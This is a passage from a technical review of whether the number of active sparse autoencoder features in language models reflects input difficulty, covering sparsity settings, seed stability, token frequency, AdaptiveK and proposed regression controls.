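Two SAEs trained on the same activation vectors can give very different counts. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight dictionary designs on one layer of OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. With each design at its default settings, the average number of active features ranged from 32.5 to 1,808. The model was the same each time, so this more than fiftyfold difference came from the dictionaries alone.

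Experiments on artificial data suggest that a wrong sparsity setting changes what the features represent as well as how many are active. If a higher setting only added detail, the choice might not matter much, because a hard input would have more active features than an easy one at every setting. Researchers could then use whichever setting was convenient.

### Synthetic data with a known number of active features

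Nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents on a given token, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial vectors built from known features. Their main model has 50 features, each a direction in 100-dimensional space at right angles to all the others. A random process makes each vector by picking the active features, giving each a strength and adding them up. Some features tend to occur together, and others tend to exclude each other. On average, 11 features are active per vector, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this average the true L0.

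They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with average counts of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE learned the 50 true features exactly. At 18, it still learned many of them, but other dictionary features were mixtures of several true ones. At 5, every dictionary feature was a mixture, and those for the most common true features were the worst.

In a smaller model with five features, of which two are active on average, the mixtures appeared only when features were correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correlated one feature, f₀, with the other four, then started an SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an average of 1.8 active features. The directions for the other four features each picked up a part of f₀, which was positive when the correlation was positive and negative when it was negative.

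Training rewards mixing concepts because a single active feature can then rebuild two of them. Suppose that 40% of inputs contain only concept 1, 40% contain concepts 1 and 2, and the rest contain neither. Each concept has strength 1, and the SAE can use only one feature per input. The correct dictionary rebuilds the first group perfectly but misses concept 2 in the second group, so its average squared error is 0.4. If the direction for concept 1 is tilted towards concept 2, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, the error rises from 0 to 0.31 on inputs with concept 1 alone but falls from 1 to 0.08 on inputs with both. The average error falls to 0.15, so gradient descent will move towards the wrong dictionary.

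The 50-feature model gave the same result. With an average count of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same average, had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove, for a simplified TopK SAE, that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more active features than the setting allows. Their proof requires only that features sometimes occur together, whereas the five-feature experiment found mixing only when features were correlated. This may be because the SAE in the proof lacks the constant vector that, in a real SAE, can supply the average of the missing content.

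Mixing affects the count as well as what the features mean. In the two-concept example, inputs with one concept and inputs with two both have a count of 1. If the setting allows the count to vary, a familiar pair of concepts may need only one mixed feature, while an unfamiliar pair needs two features. The count would then partly measure how unusual a combination is.

Reconstruction error can't be relied on to detect this problem, because SAEs trained with averages of 1 and 2 had a lower error than the correct dictionary at the same averages, though their features hardly resembled the true ones. Raising the setting later in training did not fully correct the features. An SAE whose setting was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong features, but one whose setting was lowered from 20 to 11 learned the right ones.

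### Looking for the right average in a language model

In a real model there are no true features to compare with, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary's directions. One check uses projections:

1. Take an activation vector from the training data.
2. Compute its dot product with each direction in the dictionary.
3. Repeat this for many vectors and plot all the values as a histogram.

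A direction for a single concept should have a projection near zero on most inputs, because most inputs don't contain the concept. A mixed direction contains positive and negative parts of many concepts, so its projection is more often far from zero and the histogram of its projections is wider.

For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the histogram of projections was wide for SAEs that averaged 10 or 2,000 active features, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was even narrower around zero, but had a second hump of large projections. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some features and too low for others.

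They also give each dictionary a single score, the average overlap between its directions. For directions of length one,

score = average of |dᵢ · dⱼ| over all pairs of features

The score is zero if all the directions are at right angles. If two directions have each picked up 0.3 of the same third concept, their overlap is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so widespread mixing raises the score. In the 50-feature model, the score was lowest at the true average of 11. The minimum stayed close to 11 even when the space had only 40 dimensions, where the true directions have to overlap.

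Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The score had a clear minimum for the Llama model but was almost flat over a long range for layer 5 of the Gemma model. In both cases it rose sharply once the average number of active features fell below about 200. SAEs with averages near 200 also did best on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a simple classifier uses a few features to recognise a property of a text. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they put the right average at 200 to 250. Most public SAEs with a published average are below 100.

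This is fairly good evidence that averages well below 100 are too low for these layers. It is weaker evidence that a typical token has 200 concepts. A flat score can't identify one value, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong settings. Sparse probing measures how useful features are for classification, and that usefulness might peak at a different setting from the true one. The evidence also comes from only a few layers of two small models.

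JumpReLU SAEs seemed to avoid the problem. On the 50-feature data, a wide range of penalties gave average counts close to 11, without anyone setting that number. This may be because absent features in these data have coefficients of zero and active ones usually have coefficients well above zero, so the threshold can move between the two without changing the count.

Language models may have no such gap. The average count in the JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2b ranged from far below 200 to far above it, depending on the penalty. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) also found many features close to the cutoff in TopK SAEs. Their share rose from 10% at k = 32 to 27% at k = 64 and 54% at k = 128, and hardly depended on the dictionary's width. With so many features close to the cutoff, a small change in the threshold can change the count a lot. If the penalty has a target, as in Gemma Scope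 2, the average cannot settle at a natural value even if one exists.

### From the average to a single token

In the 50-feature model, an SAE with the right average count should also have nearly the right count on each input, because it has learned the true directions and the largest strengths in a batch belong almost entirely to features that are really active. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare averages and don't report how well the counts match on individual inputs.

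An SAE can have the correct average count and still get the counts for individual inputs wrong. If two inputs have 5 and 17 true features, an SAE could activate 11 features on each, or even 17 on the first and 5 on the second, and the average would still be 11.

A larger artificial dataset would make the comparison possible. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate vectors from 16,384 features with correlations and hierarchies, with an average of 34 features active per vector. They know which features are active on each vector, but their standard measure of sparsity again compares only averages. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data and includes a control SAE whose features are meaningless because its weights are random. Its threshold was tuned so that about 25 features are active on average, matching the trained SAE it was derived from.

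Suppose an SAE detects 80% of the true features on every input and also activates 2.2 false ones. For an input with 11 true features, the count is 0.8 × 11 + 2.2 = 11, which is correct. For inputs with 5 and 17 true features, the counts are 6.2 and 15.8, so the order is right but the difference is a fifth too small. If the number of false features varies, the order can be wrong too. An input with 10 true features and 4 false ones has a count of 12, while an input with 12 true features and 1 false one has a count of 10.6.

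An SAE with the wrong average count can also rank inputs correctly, for example if it misses half of the true features on every input and adds none. To test whether counts are useful for comparing inputs, researchers would need to correlate the SAE's count with the true count across individual vectors. The artificial data already contain everything needed for this.

### How the dictionary changes the count

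The right average also depends on the width of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 features on their 50-feature data. Such an SAE should learn the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are active on average. The overlap score was lowest near 7.6, not 11, although some mixing remained at that setting.

Dictionaries for language models probably have far fewer features than the models represent. The concepts without a feature of their own are mostly rare ones. If hard inputs contain more rare concepts, such as the terms of a specialised branch of mathematics, a narrow dictionary will undercount the features in hard inputs more than those in easy ones. The missing content goes into the reconstruction error or into features that only partly fit.

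Splitting and absorption can change the difference between two inputs' feature counts without any change in the model. Suppose the model represents a golden retriever as an animal, a dog and a golden retriever, and a whale as an animal and a whale. The table shows how five possible dictionaries would encode these two inputs.

| Dictionary | Golden retriever | Whale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
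| One feature per concept | animal, dog, golden retriever: 3 | animal, whale: 2 | 1 |
| Specific features absorb the general ones | golden retriever: 1 | whale: 1 | 0 |
| Narrow, with general concepts only | animal: 1 | animal: 1 | 0 |
| "Animal" split into "pet" and "mammal" | pet, mammal, dog, golden retriever: 4 | mammal, whale: 2 | 2 |
| One feature per concept, plus three always-on features | 6 | 5 | 1 |

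Absorption is the most troublesome of these for the hypothesis because specific features replace general ones. A detailed, specific input has more concepts to represent and so should have a higher count, but absorption may leave its count no higher than a vague input's.

Splitting a feature into narrower ones leaves the count unchanged if exactly one of them is active at a time, and raises it if several are active together. Duplicate features also raise the count, since both copies can be active for the same concept. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared SAEs on Pythia-160M with average counts near 32 and found about 247 duplicated features in the ReLU design, about 15 in TopK and about 13 in BatchTopK.

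Features that are active on every token are easier to deal with, because researchers can leave them out and count again. Each one adds one to every count, which changes the percentage differences between inputs but not their ranking. For example, counts of 50 and 55 differ by 10%, but if 40 of those features are always on, the remaining counts of 10 and 15 differ by 50%. Under BatchTopK, always-on features also use up part of the fixed average. Features active on most tokens but not all are harder to deal with, because they may depend on the language or format of a text and so change the ranking too.

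### Agreement between training seeds

Two SAEs with the same design, width and sparsity setting can still differ if their weights were initialized from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in SAEs with 131,000 features for a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B.

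The sparsity setting affects how similar the dictionaries trained from different seeds are. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m with three seeds for each value of k. They call a feature stable if both of the other dictionaries contain a direction whose cosine with it is at least 0.7. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used the same cosine threshold but many more seeds for GPT-2, with 96 in their main experiment. There, they call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other dictionaries.

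| Model | Design | Average count | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | TopK | 64 | 64% |
| Pythia-70m | TopK | 128 | 56% |
| Pythia-70m | TopK | 256 | 3.4% |
| GPT-2 | TopK | 32 | 62% |
| GPT-2 | TopK | 64 | 52% |
| GPT-2 | TopK | 80 | 50% |
| GPT-2 | ReLU, L1 penalty | 62 | 81% |
| GPT-2 | JumpReLU | 29 | 62% |
| GPT-2 | JumpReLU | 93 | 60% |

The collapse at k = 256 is partly due to dead features, which never activate. They made up 69% of that dictionary, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. Activation vectors in Pythia-70m have 512 numbers, so 256 active features is an extreme setting. With that many, an SAE can probably rebuild a vector well in many ways, and each seed leads to a different one. The same k might be reasonable for Gemma-2-2b, whose vectors are more than four times as long.

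High agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the features are right. When the sparsity setting is too low, correlations in the data push every SAE towards similar mixtures of features, whatever its seed, so the low-k dictionaries in the table could be stable and still be wrong.

Low agreement does not necessarily ruin the count. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. In their main SAEs, with 16,384 features and k = 64, about 10% of features were unstable and 52% were stable. These figures imply that about 38 stable features and 3 unstable ones are active on a typical token, with the other 23 in between. Most of the features counted on a token would then be ones that at least sometimes reappear. Removing unstable features also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than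 removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

The counts could still vary between seeds because of how the unstable features are arranged. Individual unstable features rarely reappear in other dictionaries, but together they cover nearly the same region of the space in every dictionary. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true features in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the plane, but an individual feature from it reappeared in only about a quarter of the other dictionaries.

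Suppose training with one seed produces a dictionary that covers a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training with another seed produces one that uses (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The vector (3, 3) has two active features in the first dictionary and one in the second, while (3, 0) has one in the first and two in the second. Both dictionaries describe the vectors perfectly, but their counts rank the vectors' complexity in opposite orders.

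### A test for any claimed link with difficulty

If the count reflects a property of the input or the model, different dictionaries should rank inputs by count in the same order, even though the counts themselves will differ. For example, if an SAE with an average of 50 active features gives three inputs counts of 30, 45 and 75, and one with an average of 100 gives them 70, 90 and 140, the order is the same.

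Changing the sparsity setting may change how inputs rank by count, even when they all have the same activation norm. Suppose input P has three coefficients of 2 and input Q has twelve coefficients of 1, so both have a squared norm of 12. With a threshold of 1.5, P has three active features and Q has none. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 leaves P at three but raises Q to twelve. If P were an easy question and Q a hard one, a researcher could find that the harder question has fewer active features or more, depending on the setting.

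A useful test would count the active features on the same tokens with several dictionaries that differ in one respect at a time. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two of the resulting token rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It makes sense to change the seed first. If two seeds disagree, dictionaries that differ more are unlikely to agree better, and averaging counts over many tokens may be necessary. The sparsity setting, width and design can follow, leaving out TopK because its count is constant. Any difference in count between hard and easy inputs should also have the same direction in every dictionary.

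Passing the test would not establish a link with difficulty. A ranking that only reflects the activation norm could pass every stage, because the norm doesn't depend on the dictionary.

No one seems to have run this test on the counts of individual tokens. The closest published comparison is in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, by Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026). They used three SAEs of the same width on the same layer of Gemma-2-2b. One was a Matryoshka SAE, a BatchTopK variant in which smaller parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the vector on their own. For each of four tasks, they selected the features that were active at the final token of at least 90% of the prompts and that met a similar requirement within groups of related prompts.

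| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a sequence of random words | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Giving the label that goes with certain trigger words | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| Translating a word | 27 | 14 | 16 |
| Completing a rule with invented words | 78 | 22 | 20 |

Hoang and colleagues warn that raw counts are hard to compare across designs, because they differ in sparsity and in when their features activate. For the last task, the ReLU SAE has nearly four times as many active features as the Matryoshka SAE. But the tasks fall in the same order under all three designs, which would be unlikely if the counts depended only on the design.

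This agreement is encouraging, but the numbers describe what a task's prompts have in common, not how many features are active. That is why TopK can give different numbers for different tasks. Prompts with similar wording will share more features, and the rule-completion prompts repeat the same sentence pattern. The order of the tasks could therefore come from the templates, and Hoang and colleagues did not grade the tasks by difficulty.

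## Feature counts across ordinary text

Most tokens in ordinary text pose no problem to solve, so ordinary text can show how much the active feature count varies for reasons other than difficulty. One such reason is token frequency. An SAE's training data contains the vector for "the" far more often than the vector for "ocelot", and the SAE gets better at reconstructing the more frequent vectors.

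### Common tokens activate fewer features

*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) measured this imbalance and its effect on RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, many short token sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence. The training loss averages over all tokens, so reconstructing a very common sequence slightly better lowers the loss more than reconstructing a rare one much better.

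When single tokens were preceded only by the marker at the start of a text, more common tokens activated fewer features and had lower reconstruction error. Longer sequences followed the same pattern, although the fall in error was weaker for pairs of tokens. A single token comes with no context or question, so difficulty can't explain the differences between single tokens.

Dooms and Wilhelm's explanation is that a very common token has its own feature, while rarer tokens share features with others of similar meaning. For example, "dog" might have its own feature and a count of 1, while "ocelot" might activate separate features for cats, wild animals and words of Mexican origin, for a count of 3. Both words may take the same amount of computation to process.

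An estimated 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. At layer 8, 76% of the features needed only a single token to activate. A minority responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings. In a dictionary like this, a high count of active features may only mean that a token is rare.

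GPT-2 Small is an old model, but there is some evidence of the same dependence in newer ones. Ma and colleagues examined the features that ranked highest as apparent detectors of reasoning in Gemma 3 and other models. In each of their main configurations, between 30% and 78% of these features had more than half of their activation concentrated on a few tokens. These percentages can't be applied to a whole dictionary, because the researchers selected the features for their link with reasoning. But they show that even features selected this way can depend heavily on particular tokens.

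Another possible explanation is that rare words need more computation. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026), which estimates the density of a model's computation without counting SAE features, found denser computation when the model predicted rarer words. But that result concerns the word the model is about to produce, whereas Dooms and Wilhelm varied the token it had just read. The imbalance in SAE training could also raise the counts for rare tokens even if the model did the same amount of computation for every token. So a link between rarity and the count is not evidence for the hypothesis until someone separates the two explanations.

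### What a per-token bias removes

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give the decoder a lookup table with one learned vector T(t) for each token t in the vocabulary:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c + T(t)

Each table entry starts training as the activation vector that its token has directly after the start marker, halved in the recommended version. The unchanged encoder still reads the whole activation vector, but the table now supplies the part that depends only on the current token, so features that rebuild this part no longer lower the loss much. The table works because a token's vector stays fairly close to its context-free version even in deep layers.

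At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, these Tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs while using about 25% fewer active features. This suggests that roughly a quarter of the features typically active in an ordinary SAE may serve to identify the token. The table also helped in Pythia-1.4B. With 50 active features, replacing the real vector with the reconstruction raised the model's loss at layer 12 by 4.5% with the table and 7.6% without it. At layer 20, the increases were 12.1% and 15.5%.

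In a small blind test, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from each SAE on a scale from 1 (detects a single token) to 5 (has a deep meaning). Adding the table raised the average rating from 1.1 to 2.9 for the standard design and from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK. They call these ratings preliminary, but a rise is expected if the table identifies tokens in place of the features.

A count from a Tokenized SAE is therefore a better candidate for measuring what the context adds, if the design lets the count vary. The count could still depend on how common a phrase is, because the table has an entry for "York" but none for "New York". Common phrases can keep their own features, while rare phrases may need several. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to longer sequences, which would remove more of this effect.

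### Position, surprisal and entropy

No published study seems to report a correlation between the active feature count of individual tokens and their surprisal, or the entropy of the model's next prediction. The same is true for position and context length in dictionaries where the count can vary freely, though there is some indirect evidence for position, mostly from reconstruction error.

Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, and hypothesised that the residual stream holds more features there. Their TopK SAEs use a fixed number of features per token, so any extra content has to appear as error. *Gemma Scope* reports a similar pattern for the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error starts close to zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. For residual-stream SAEs, it keeps rising, then gradually levels off. For attention-output SAEs, it is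 almost flat after 100 tokens. For feed-forward SAEs, it peaks around the tenth token, then falls slightly.

By contrast, measures of the model's own activity can fall as the context gets longer. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) studied language models trained so that most of their internal activations are zero. The number of non-zero activations was much higher for the first tokens of a sequence and fell steeply after that. *Sparse or Dense?* also found that computation was less dense in longer contexts for some models, while others were less sensitive to context length.

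These results fit together if a residual-stream SAE describes the model's state, which contains little at the start of a text, while the model's own activations reflect how much processing it does to make up for the missing context. A feature count could then rise over the first hundred tokens while processing per token falls. This is a guess, since none of these studies measured both quantities on the same tokens, but it is still a good reason to compare easy and hard inputs only at similar positions in the text.

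*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) comes closest to measuring a link between feature count and surprisal. It tries to predict the size of the reconstruction error from the token's identity, its feature count, its activation norm and the model's loss, which is a form of surprisal. Each of these did significantly worse than a linear prediction from the full activation vector, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity did best. The paper doesn't report the correlation between feature count and loss, but its data include both for each token, so computing it would take little extra work.

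### Dictionaries that move features between tokens

Several designs let the number of active features vary between tokens, and the papers that introduce them often describe the tokens with more features as more difficult or complex. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats sparsity as a limit on how many token-feature pairs can be active in a batch. TopK divides these pairs equally between the tokens, while Mutual Choice allocates them in almost the same way as BatchTopK.

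Feature Choice puts the limit on the features instead. Each feature is active on a set number of tokens in the batch, and a token's count is the number of features that include it. Ayonrinde found that the frequencies of features in existing SAEs closely follow a Zipf curve, like the frequencies of words, and therefore allows the i-th most common feature a number of tokens proportional to

1/(i + β)^α, with α ≈ 1 and β ≈ 6.8 for GPT-2

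This design almost eliminates features that never activate, but it makes a token's count harder to interpret, because the count depends on the other tokens in the batch. Suppose a feature for French text has a quota of 20 tokens per batch. In a batch without any French, the feature would still activate on the 20 tokens that most resemble French, adding one to each of their counts. In a batch full of French, it would not activate on most of the French tokens.

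Ayonrinde scaled every activation vector to length one, so differences in norm can't explain why Mutual Choice gives some tokens more features. But the paper uses "difficult" to mean hard to reconstruct, and Ayonrinde suggests that such tokens may represent complex or rare concepts. Given Dooms and Wilhelm's results, rarity alone could account for much of the variation in feature counts.

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, object that the variation under BatchTopK is largely incidental, because several high strengths may reflect redundancy or noise. They add a small network g that reads the activation vector and chooses a count for it:

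k̂ = k_max · σ(g(x))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and k_max is the highest count allowed. The training loss depends mainly on the reconstruction error unless the average k̂ exceeds a chosen budget, which adds a penalty. The network therefore learns to assign more features where they reduce the error most.

Stępień and colleagues illustrate the result with pictures and sentences. A picture of a flying eagle against a plain background gets few features, while one of a man in sunglasses showing his lobsters gets many. Sentences that require more context and knowledge also get more features. The network was trained without complexity labels, so a link between k̂ and an outside rating of complexity would be a real finding. That finding would still be about how much an extra feature improves the reconstruction. If the input vectors differ in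 length, longer ones also offer larger reductions in squared error, which would favour giving them more features for a reason unrelated to content.

### AdaptiveK and its circular evidence

AdaptiveK appears to provide the most direct evidence for the hypothesis. Yao and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK Sparse Autoencoders*, and the later version by Yao, Zhang and Du (2026), *AdaptiveK*, describe SAEs that use more features for more complex texts. They built them in three steps:

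1. GPT-4.1-mini rated passages of text for complexity from 0 to 10.
2. A linear probe learned to predict this rating from the activation vector of the passage's last token.
3. A formula turned the predicted rating into the number of features that the SAE could use.

With c as the predicted rating, the formula is

k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) / (1 + exp(−s · ((c − c_min)/(c_max − c_min) − 0.5)))

In the main experiments, k_min is 20, k_max is 320, and s, which controls how steeply the count rises, is 6. A predicted rating of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 gives 20 + 300/2 = 170 features.

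On Pythia-70M, a very small model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings and accounted for about half of their variance. Rank correlations were higher in larger models, at 0.81 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that activation vectors contain information about whatever GPT-4.1-mini rated. But the rating instructions include the share of words outside the 5,000 most frequent, average word length and the amount of technical vocabulary. Vocabulary makes up 20% of the total, and required specialist knowledge makes up another 15%. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting rare words.

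Both versions give a range of 103 to 394 features, depending on complexity. The upper figure can't be right, because k_max is 320. With s = 6, the sigmoid gives 34 features at a predicted rating of 0 and 306 at a rating of 10, so it doesn't reach its limits within the rating scale. Those two counts are exactly the lowest and highest in the plot for Qwen3-8B. The accompanying chart has counts of 103 and 91 for its two simplest texts and 294 and 269 for its two most complex ones, so 394 is probably a misprint for 294.

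Yao and colleagues also give six example texts with their ratings, predictions and counts. The calculated counts come from putting each predicted rating into the formula.

| Text | Rating | Predicted rating | Calculated count | Count allowed | Features active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of job titles in French | 1.2 | 3.18 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Record of a web request | 3.5 | 4.26 | 137 | 137 | 137 |
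| Discussion questions about a novel | 5.2 | 5.39 | 187 | 187 | 187 |
| Program code | 6.2 | 6.05 | 216 | 216 | 216 |
| Physics research | 9.1 | 9.19 | 298 | 298 | 242 |
| Mathematical definitions | 9.6 | 8.91 | 294 | 294 | 294 |

The formula reproduces every allowance, so the rise from 95 to 294 features follows from the predicted ratings alone. If the probe had predicted the number of vowels in a text, texts with more vowels would have had more active features. AdaptiveK's designers built the relationship between complexity and feature count into the SAE, so its results can't confirm that complexity raises the count. Only the physics text had fewer active features than its allowance, presumably because just 242 features had positive strength. This is the only case in the table where the SAE itself affected the count, and it lowered the count of a highly rated text.

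Yao and colleagues observe that the relationship between rating and feature count becomes more linear in larger models. A more accurate probe is enough to explain this. With perfect predictions, a text rated 1 would get 45 features. Texts rated between 0 and 2 averaged 140 features in Pythia-70M, where prediction errors pull many estimates towards the middle of the scale, and 99 in Qwen3-8B, where the probe is more accurate.

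For Gemma-2-9B, the count rises from 267 at the tenth token to 282 at the hundredth and 290 at the thousandth. This shows only that the probe predicts slightly higher complexity later in a text, so it doesn't supply the missing measurement of count against context length.

### What better reconstruction shows

The reconstruction results aren't circular in the same way. Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK has a lower reconstruction error than seven other designs at the same average number of active features. Suppose adding or removing one feature changes the error by 3 on a text rated complex and by 1 on a text rated simple. Moving a feature from the simple text to the complex one lowers the total error by 2 without changing the average count. If this is why AdaptiveK does better, extra features reduce the error more for vectors from texts rated complex, which the formula could not have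 guaranteed.

However, AdaptiveK differs from the other designs in more than its allocation of features. It has a different loss, and a final stage trains the probe and the SAE together. One of Yao and colleagues' own tests on Gemma-2-2B also suggests that the allocation matters little. They changed s, which controls how strongly the count depends on the predicted rating:

| s | Lowest and highest count | Average count | Share of variance explained |
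|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 to 225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 118 to 267 | 203 | 0.741 |
| 6 | 96 to 291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 8 | 80 to 304 | 222 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58 to 315 | 232 | 0.742 |

From the first row to the last, the range of counts triples and the average rises by 23%, but the share of variance explained hardly changes. Yao and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but it would also be expected if most of the advantage over other designs came from another part of the training. Setting s to 0 would settle the question, because it would give every text 170 features and leave the rest of the method unchanged. Another useful control would assign the same set of counts to texts at random.

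Even a clear benefit from the allocation would show only that some texts are harder to rebuild, not that they are harder to answer. "Is an axolotl an animal?" is easy to answer, although it contains a rare word that may need several features. "Is 221 a prime number?" uses common tokens, yet many people would have to try several divisors before finding that 221 is 13 × 17. The mathematical definitions in the table above got 294 features, although they contain no problem to solve.

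A vector can be easy to reconstruct and still matter a great deal to the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error at the first token position was very low relative to the vector's size. But in layers where the first token's vector has a very large norm, replacing it with its reconstruction damaged the model's predictions more than the same replacement at other positions. Later tokens attend to the first one, and a small relative error in a huge vector can still be large in absolute terms.

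### Reading the count together with the error

Two vectors can have the same count even when the SAE misses much more of one than of the other, as in the earlier comparison of one strong concept with 144 weak ones. Engels and colleagues used dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to study what the missing part contains. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text to limit the effect of position on the results.

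They divide the error into three parts:

error = missing features + dense content + mistakes by the SAE

Part of an SAE's reconstruction error comes from concepts for which the dictionary has no direction, part from dense content that has no sparse description, and part from imperfect feature strengths and directions. A larger dictionary can reduce the first part, but probably not the other two. In line with this, one paper found that the tokens small SAEs reconstruct badly are mostly the same ones that larger SAEs reconstruct badly. It also found that a linear function of the activation vector could predict between 70% and 95% of the variance in the size of the error. The error therefore varies systematically from token to token, and a comparison of feature counts that ignores it could be biased.

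The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct also affects the model's output. Engels and colleagues split this error into a part that is linearly predictable from the activation vector and a remainder. Leaving out either one raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. They also cite Wes Gurnee's earlier finding that SAE errors harm predictions more than random changes of the same size. In later studies, this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activation vectors. SAE errors may therefore be no worse than other realistic changes, but a count of active features still omits content that the model uses.

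In another experiment, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and each token's feature count fixed, but replaced the encoder's single pass with a step-by-step search for better features and strengths. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, so the encoder had not found the best solution for that number of features, and slightly fewer could probably have matched its original error. The active feature count therefore depends on the encoder, and can be higher than the minimum needed for a given error.

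The measure of error also needs care, because massive activations can hide the error outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan give a simple correction. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance and the SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly,

unexplained share outside that direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

The unexplained share of the remaining content is about 33 times the reported figure when w = 0.97, as in GPT-2, and about 4.6 times when w = 0.78, as in Gemma-2-2B. Even with the better measure, the standard SAEs with 64 active features left 12% to 33% of this content unexplained.

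A researcher could combine feature count and error by fixing an error level and counting the features each token needs to reach it. For example, features could be added in order of strength until the unexplained share outside the dominant direction falls below 30%. A token that reaches this level with 20 features can be described more compactly than one that needs 90. Tokens that never reach it would form a separate group, since no number of features from that dictionary describes them adequately.

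### Separating surprisal from the other causes

Rare tokens tend to be surprising, and they activate more features even without any context. The count would therefore probably correlate with surprisal even if the model's predictions had no effect on it. A regression can test for this by estimating each influence while holding the others fixed. For the token at position t, it could take this form:

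count = a(token) + b₁ · surprisal + b₂ · entropy + b₃ · norm + g(t) + remainder

The term a(token) is a separate baseline for each token. It accounts for the token's frequency, length and everything else that stays the same wherever the token appears. The regression therefore compares each occurrence of a token only with other occurrences of the same token, for example "the" where the model gave it a high probability and "the" where the probability was low. The term g(t) is a flexible curve for position.

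Surprisal here is that of the token the model has just read, and entropy is that of its prediction for the next token. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) looks for the two separately in activation vectors. It also considers the entropy of the model's earlier prediction for the current token. Adding that entropy to the regression would help distinguish an unlikely token where many were possible, such as a name in a list, from one that contradicts a confident prediction.

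The following numbers are invented to show how the control works. All six occurrences have the same position and the same entropy.

| Token | Surprisal in bits | Activation norm | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| the | 3 | 12 | 45 |
| the | 5 | 12 | 46 |
| lemma | 9 | 10 | 70 |
| lemma | 11 | 12 | 75 |
| lemma | 13 | 12 | 76 |

A regression on surprisal alone gives 3.4 more features per bit. Most of this comes from the difference between the two words, since "lemma" is more surprising and has more active features. With a separate intercept for each word, the slope falls to 1.5. Part of this effect comes from the norm, which is lowest for the least surprising occurrence of each word. Adding the norm to the regression lowers the slope to 0.5 features per bit, and each extra unit of norm adds 2 features.

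In real text, the starting levels are reliable only for tokens that occur many times, so the researcher would have to drop the rarest ones. Many features in GPT-2 respond to pairs of tokens, so the regression should also include the previous token, or the researcher could use a Tokenized SAE. Each document also needs its own starting level, since features for its language or genre can stay active throughout. The reconstruction error should be the outcome of a second regression instead of a control in the first, because the SAE determines the count and the error together. If surprising tokens had the same count as expected ones but a larger error, the first regression alone would not show the difference.

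A positive b₁ would mean that the model uses more features on tokens it didn't expect. b₂ is more relevant to the hypothesis, because the activation vector at a token helps produce the model's next prediction. But high entropy doesn't always mean there is more to work out, as with the coin toss. Testing for a link with difficulty therefore requires problems with known difficulty grades.

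## Sparsity across graded levels of task difficulty

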